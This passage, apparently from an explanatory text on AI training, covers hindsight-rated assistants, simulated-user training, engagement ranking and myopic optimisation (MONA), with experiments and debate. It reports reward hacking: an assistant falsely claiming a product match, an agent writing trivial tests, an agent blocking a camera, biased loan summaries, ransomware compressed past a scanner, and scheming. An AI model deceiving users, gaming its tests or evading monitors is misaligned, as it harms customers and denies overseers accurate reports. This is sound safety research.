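One remedy is to ask for the rating later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares immediate and later ratings using a shopping assistant. The assistant knows the features of three products, while the customer has to ask about them. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys a product without a required feature gets −1. Otherwise the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so it is 1 for the best purchase.

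Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution and none of the three has it. An honest assistant says so, and the customer gets a payoff of 0. An assistant that falsely claims a match may get a better rating at the end of the conversation, but the customer gets −1. The customer bases the rating on a forecast of how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can influence that forecast.

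Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models with two methods, using a larger language model to play the customer and judge each conversation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training on ratings or comparisons of a model's responses, the simulated customer judged the conversation as soon as it ended. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the simulated customer made a decision and learned how it had turned out before judging the conversation. Satisfaction rose during training with both methods, but utility rose only with RLHS and fell below zero with RLHF.

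They then tested the trained assistants on 200 people. Participants rated the service once after deciding whether to buy, and again after any buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
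| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The negative utility means the other assistant's customers would have done better on average by buying nothing.

The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the assistant's words cannot influence them. The designers can ensure this by keeping the conversation out of the simulator's input. Otherwise, the assistant could again benefit from an exaggerated claim. Approval based on an overseer's forecast, discussed in the next section, has the same problem.

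The test favoured hindsight, because a single fact settled whether the purchase was a mistake. It also covered only ten shopping scenarios, in which participants chose from a few set questions and received prewritten answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice whose effects unfold in many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

### Rewards over whole conversations

A chatbot can lose a later benefit within a single conversation, too. If a request is ambiguous, asking a question makes the current reply less useful but may lead to a better result. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained a model to take this into account. To score a reply, their method simulates several ways in which the conversation might continue, with a language model playing the user. The reply's reward is the average, over these continuations, of

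task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + judge's score

Here "tokens" is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets the penalty for length, and another language model rates how engaging the conversation was from 0 to 1. The simulation runs for up to w further turns. At w = 0, the reward covers only the conversation up to the current reply.

In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One reply guesses what the user wants and provides code, and the other asks. A judge of immediate helpfulness prefers the code. If the replies are scored only on task success, both get zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. If the score accounts for the next two or three turns, the question scores much higher, because the user's answer leads to correct code.

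After training, the model did better than an untrained copy whose prompt told it to ask questions:

| | Prompted to ask questions | Trained with simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a document to the intended one (BLEU score) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding problems solved | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity when editing documents (out of 100) | 62 | 92 |

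This comparison mixes the effect of looking ahead with the effect of training itself. To isolate the effect of looking ahead, Wu and colleagues ran a separate test on document editing. They trained versions with the same reward components but different values of w, the number of future turns considered. The versions that looked ahead did better than the one with w = 0. The researchers considered two turns a good compromise between quality and the amount of computation.

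In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and took 10.4% less time than the original. But its habit of asking questions, which helps in long conversations, can waste a turn in short ones. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it also learned to ask unnecessarily, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90% to 72%.

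A model trained this way learns to respond well to its simulated user, who may behave differently from a real one. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training copies of the same assistant with the same judges and varying only the simulator. In a study with 283 people, when the simulator was a language model told to play a user, the trained assistant won 51% of comparisons with the untrained version, no better than chance. It had earned higher rewards only from the simulated user during training. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, the assistant won 58%.

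These results are compatible with the benefits that Wu and colleagues found, because the tasks, models and reward rules differed. They show that how much a longer horizon helps depends on how accurately the system predicts people's responses. Using a larger simulator trained on real messages helped, but using a larger role-playing model did not.

Later work tries to improve the simulated users further. *MIMESIS* (2026) combines rewards for complete conversations with notes on individual replies, based on the simulated user's thoughts and reactions. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulators to rate the assistant as well as talk to it, and their ratings match those of real users more closely than a prompted model's do. An assistant trained on such ratings still has an incentive to please the simulator, which is safe only if the ratings reflect what helps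 real people.

### Wrong horizon or wrong measure

Counting later results can make matters worse if the system counts the wrong ones. Suppose the news app adds a third article, designed to keep readers anxiously checking for updates. Readers click on it 28% of the time, and 95% of all readers shown it return, so it brings 0.28 + 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.57 clicks over both visits. Suppose also that readers, on reflection, value the sensational article at 0, the informative one at 2 and this one at −1.

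With γ = 0, the app still starts with the sensational article. With γ = 1, it starts with the anxious one, and readers end up worse off than with γ = 0. If the app were scored on the readers' own valuation, it would choose the informative article even at γ = 0.

An objective can be wrong because it covers too short a period (a horizon error) or because it measures the wrong thing (a measurement error). If a system maximises engagement, correcting only the horizon gives it an incentive to change its users, an incentive that Krueger and colleagues studied with a simulated news recommender.

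Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction. This does not show that the algorithm had an incentive to change opinions, since a feed optimized only for immediate engagement could have the same side effect.

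Immediate engagement is often a better predictor of whether people keep using a platform than of what they value. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 experiment in which largely chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. So ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform. But many of the experts consulted for the paper had found that engaging content tended to be of lower quality. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them.

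Replacing engagement with well-being as the goal of ranking is difficult. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Even a large experiment may fail to detect an effect that small, so an algorithm can learn little from it. They think surveys about individual posts and better measures of quality are more promising.

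Short-term substitutes for a long-run goal can also stop working once a company optimises them. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the platform starts sending a notification every seventh day, it can raise seven-day activity without affecting 60-day activity. The measure then no longer tracks the platform's goal, even though the goal is right and the horizon is suitable.

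Developers can find out which error they face by changing one thing at a time. Facebook's experiment with weaker filters compared overall activity after one month and after two years, and the result changed sign, which suggests that the error came from the horizon. The CollabLLM test with different values of w also changed only the horizon. In the shopping study, participants gave their second rating shortly after the first, and the main difference was what they knew. A customer who never discovers the missing feature might give a favourable rating even a year later.

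OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update point to different errors. The first emphasises short-term feedback, while the second suggests that user ratings gained too much influence relative to other signals. In response, OpenAI promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That would discourage flattery if users tire of it or regret the decisions it led to, but not if they remain satisfied with advice that harms them.

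## Short-sighted training chosen as a safeguard

A longer horizon gives a system more ways to exploit a flawed measure, as the news app example showed. Some AI safety researchers therefore want to train powerful agents only on immediate rewards and have an overseer consider the long-term consequences.

### The argument for leaving out later rewards

The argument has five premises:

1. Designers cannot write a reward that always matches what they want, so some unwanted behaviour earns a high reward.
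2. Some of this reward hacking takes several steps. An early step, such as covering a sensor, earns nothing itself but makes a high reward available later.
3. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early step with the later reward, and so makes the step more common even if nobody notices the problem.
4. An agent trained only on immediate rewards gets no credit for the early step unless the step earns a good reward by itself.
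5. To an overseer, a step that merely prepares a reward hack rarely looks better than honest work.

If all five conditions hold, training gives the agent no incentive to set up later misbehavior, even misbehavior that no overseer could have detected. The agent might still misbehave for other reasons.

The first three premises describe a current problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, on the same multi-step tasks with software tools. R1-Zero, which received additional reinforcement learning, hacked its rewards substantially more often. Critics mostly dispute the fifth premise.

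### Foresight from an overseer

An agent trained with γ = 0 and nothing else would be bad at most long tasks, because it would learn to skip any step whose benefit comes later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way round this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They compare three objectives for an action taken at step i:

- ordinary training: rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … until the task ends
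- one-step training: rᵢ
- MONA: rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another AI model, but must make the estimate without seeing the action's consequences.

An ordinary agent learns the value of what follows an action from the rewards it later receives. Under MONA, the overseer predicts it.

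Rewarding each step of a task does not by itself make training short-sighted. Developers often reward each step but still train the agent to maximise the sum of these rewards, so the agent can learn to take an early step because it increases later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues also use a causal diagram to analyse incentives. They say an agent has an incentive to control a variable if its action can influence a reward in its objective through that variable. They prove that ordinary training gives the agent an incentive to control the present and all later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. An agent trained with MONA can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step, but not by preparing to mislead the overseer later.

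The theorem shows what the objective rewards, but not what a trained agent will do. If the first step of a reward hack happens to earn high approval, an agent can take that step by accident and then exploit the result. Selecting agents by their total results can also restore the incentive, as Krueger and colleagues found with their outer loops.

### Writing tests and then code

In the first experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) solved programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output, and then wrote a program. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten runs of each training method.

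Another copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program earned a reward equal to the share of the model's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. This reward had ten times the weight of the test rating.

The model could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests. Ordinary training also credited the tests with the reward the program later earned, while MONA credited them only with their own rating. The ratings and rewards were otherwise the same.

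After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating consistently. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function, which made its program eight characters longer than the cheating one and lowered its reward by 0.016.

Ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA, but the resulting programs did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both agents tried multi-step cheating during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its agent never discovered it.

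It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025), an interview with one of MONA's designers, Filan points out that a trivial test can be correct and so earn full marks. Lindner replies that the model had no initial tendency to write such tests and that MONA gave it no reason to start. He also thinks the rating model probably gave thorough tests higher ratings, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The experiment shows that MONA removed an incentive to cheat, but the quality of the tests may have depended on the rating model rewarding more than its instructions specified.

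### Blocking the camera

The second experiment used a simulated four-by-four grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per move, and each episode lasted at most 50 moves. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected a box going in. But the agent could block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

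Cheating always earned the agent more reward if it could finish in time. The penalties for moving totaled at most 0.5, so the agent earned at least 1.5 for two boxes and less than 1 for one.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that solved the task as intended, then varied how many moves ahead the agent optimised. The fully short-sighted agent delivered one box, while agents with long horizons learned to block the camera. Adding random errors to the approval made the short-sighted agent less reliable. But even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good results without cheating.

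They also trained neural networks on the task. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these final rates from the data they released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA with exact approval |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the camera and cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Delivered one box as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% |

In a further test, the network always cheated at the start. MONA training replaced the cheating with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as it needed to train a network from scratch. Short-sighted training can therefore undo a learned reward hack as well as steer the agent away from discovering one.

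The overseer's approval in this experiment came from a complete solution to the task, which people will not have for the difficult work they want advanced agents to do.

### When approval depends on outcomes

An overseer could try to improve its predictions by having another system finish the task and checking the result. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that summarised loan applications. A non-learning copy of the model then decided each loan from the summary, and the approval the agent received depended on whether that decision earned a reward.

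The agent was supposed to ignore applicants' nationality, but the data rewarded decisions that took it into account. The agent learned to write more negative summaries for one nationality, which led the frozen model to make the rewarded decisions. Although the agent was trained to optimize only one step ahead, the approval it received for that step reflected the later reward.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

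| Basis for approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicting how the overseer would finish the task | Allows only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicting how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Rejects good plans the overseer cannot follow |
| Asking a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from cheating |
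| Having the overseer finish the task in a simulation | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a reward hack |
| Having the agent finish the task in a simulation | Restores most incentives of ordinary training |
| Observing the real outcome | Is ordinary training under another name |

They recommend the second option in many cases, because people can often recognise a good step that they would not have thought of.

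This advice conflicts with using hindsight ratings for the shopping assistant. Those ratings remove the reward for misleading people's forecasts, but they give a system an incentive to influence the outcome people see. Approval based on forecasts removes that incentive but rewards misleading the people who make them. Farquhar and colleagues prefer forecasts for very capable agents and would use other methods to deal with flattery.

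### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training has a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. The drawback is that an overseer must predict what an action will lead to. With ordinary training, the overseer only has to recognise a good outcome, and the agent works out which actions produced it.

Ngo also doubts that approval creates different incentives from ordinary rewards. The Q-learner with γ = 0.8 described earlier learned values of 15 for cooperating with a cooperative tit-for-tat partner and 14.6 for defecting. If an overseer gives a short-sighted agent these numbers as immediate scores, it will cooperate, just as a far-sighted agent would with the ordinary payoffs.

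The conversion also works in reverse. Subtracting 0.8 times the best score in the next round from each action's score gives 15 − 0.8 × 15 = 3 for cooperating and 14.6 − 0.8 × 12 = 5 for defecting, which are the original payoffs. Any set of scores for actions can be converted in this way into a reward that would make a perfectly far-sighted agent behave identically. An agent may also have to think about distant consequences to predict the scores, so short-sighted training does not necessarily stop it from planning ahead.

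The overseer can even be manipulated by their own forecast. In Ngo's example, an AI writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the rest of the book, which contains pro-AI propaganda. If the imagined book persuades the overseer, or just seems likely to sell, the overseer approves the first paragraph and training reinforces the whole plan.

Lindner accepts that the best policy under MONA could still be harmful, but considers training unlikely to find it. Training changes a model gradually, and each change has to increase approval. A set-up step that looks odd to the overseer gets less approval than an ordinary one, even if the overseer never discovers its purpose. Two objectives can therefore have the same best policy and still produce different trained models.

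Filan describes an admittedly unrealistic case in which gradual changes do lead to harm. An AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves people slightly drugged and pleased. The overseer approves because they foresee being pleased, and they approve of a stronger version even more. Lindner concedes the point and says that the later outcome has influenced the approval.

The two agree that MONA is most vulnerable when an overseer can foresee a good result but not the harmful way the agent will reach it. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve the set-up, and one who foresees both will object. Lindner expects this situation to be rare. Filan suggests that it could arise when an AI sets up a company or a program to pursue a target, since an overseer may be confident that the company or program will succeed without knowing how. People often delegate work on this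 basis, so the fifth premise is least secure for agents that can delegate.

### Failures that remain within one step

MONA does not prevent reward hacking that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, an agent could write good tests and then a program that simply listed the expected answers. The penalty for long code discouraged this, but MONA did not. Flattery is another example, because one pleasing reply can earn approval immediately. Lindner describes the usual training of chatbots on single responses as already "kind of MONA", so short-sighted training has not solved the problem of flattery.

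An agent that works in hour-long steps, with the overseer judging its approach after each one, has fewer ways to cause harm than one that works in day-long steps, but also less chance to find a good strategy. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people could not reverse.

An agent may also have learned far-sighted habits in other training. Language models learn from text by people who plan ahead, and developers may train them on long tasks before or after using MONA. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a character of its own might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

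Approval could even contribute to such habits. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith examines whether an AI might behave well in training to gain power later. He argues that training for long-term goals makes the motives behind such scheming more likely, even if the training uses short episodes. This concern applies to MONA, which uses short episodes to teach an agent useful long-term behaviour. The camera experiment showed that MONA can remove an existing habit of cheating, but the experiment's small network did not understand its own training, so it could not have used that understanding to hide such a motive.

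### How much performance the agent loses

Under MONA, an agent won't learn plans that its overseer cannot understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn.

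Filan, who follows computer Go, is less sure. Commentators found the move strange but did not dismiss it, and people can often understand a program's surprising opening moves after looking about ten moves ahead. Filan proposes training a Go program using a good amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to see how far it could surpass that player.

A MONA agent can do better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA agent will earn at least as much as the expert. Suppose the expert always defects against tit-for-tat, at γ = 0.8. The expert's total discounted payoff is 9 when the partner is about to cooperate and 5 when the partner is about to defect. With a partner about to cooperate, cooperating then scores 3 + 0.8 × 9 = 10.2 and defecting scores 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9, so the agent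 cooperates.

The agent therefore cooperates in every round and earns a discounted total of 15, compared with the expert's 9. It has improved on the expert by changing one move at a time, but this method does not always produce the best policy. At γ = 0.6, it again leads to steady cooperation, worth 7.50, although alternating is worth 7.81.

### Advice in 2025 and tests in 2026

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could usually notice reward hacking and correct the reward. They advised better monitoring first.

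Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust their monitor to catch them. Suppose an agent tasked with making money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner detects the malicious code. If developers use the scanner's warnings as a penalty in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn the agent no extra approval. Farquhar and colleagues expected such cases to matter more as agents grew more capable.

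Heath's 2026 study is a limited replication. The comparison of neural networks in the table above uses the original data, not new training runs of the same length. Heath reran the simpler version of the experiment and also replaced the exact approval with approval from small models that had learned to predict intended behaviour and cheating.

In the best of these runs, the agent did not cheat, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat, so the result does not show that learned approval is safe. Longer training might have improved the agent or brought the cheating back.

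Providing the approval also takes a lot of work. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expert knowledge and careful labelling. It adds that each extra component of a reward gives the agent something else to exploit. Lindner said in 2025 that the project had not achieved the realistic demonstrations it had hoped for. Heath's study uses the same small grid, so it does not provide them either.

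### Where the reasons to reciprocate come from

Most of the cooperation described so far depended on agents that valued later rounds, but an agent trained with MONA will reciprocate only if the overseer's approval gives it a reason to. With a cooperative tit-for-tat partner, defecting earns 2 more in the current round, so the agent will cooperate only if that brings over 2 more in approval. At γ = 0.8, an overseer who correctly predicts the best play from then on will value the partner's continued cooperation at 2.4, which is just enough.

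The overseer can be short-sighted in any of the ways an agent can. An overseer who assumes that the partner's moves are fixed will give both actions the same approval, and the agent will defect. An overseer who ignores that the partner learns may approve of unconditional cooperation and so teach the partner to exploit the agent.

The overseer can also withhold approval from some kinds of far-sighted behaviour. The language model that trained its partner to accept an average payoff of 0.10 was choosing moves to raise its own total payoff over five games. Under MONA, each move in such a plan would need either a good immediate reward or the overseer's approval.

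Farquhar and colleagues tried to test whether short-sighted training prevents collusion. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a private limit on what it could pay, and each had the higher limit in half of the auctions. The researchers expected that ordinary training would teach the agents to take turns winning for a penny, and that training on one auction at a time would keep them competing.

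During ordinary training, the agents tried signals, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to show a high limit and 0.01 to show a low one. But they did not keep this up, and under both methods they ended up bidding as high as their limits allowed. Because ordinary training did not produce lasting collusion, the experiment could not show whether MONA would have prevented it.
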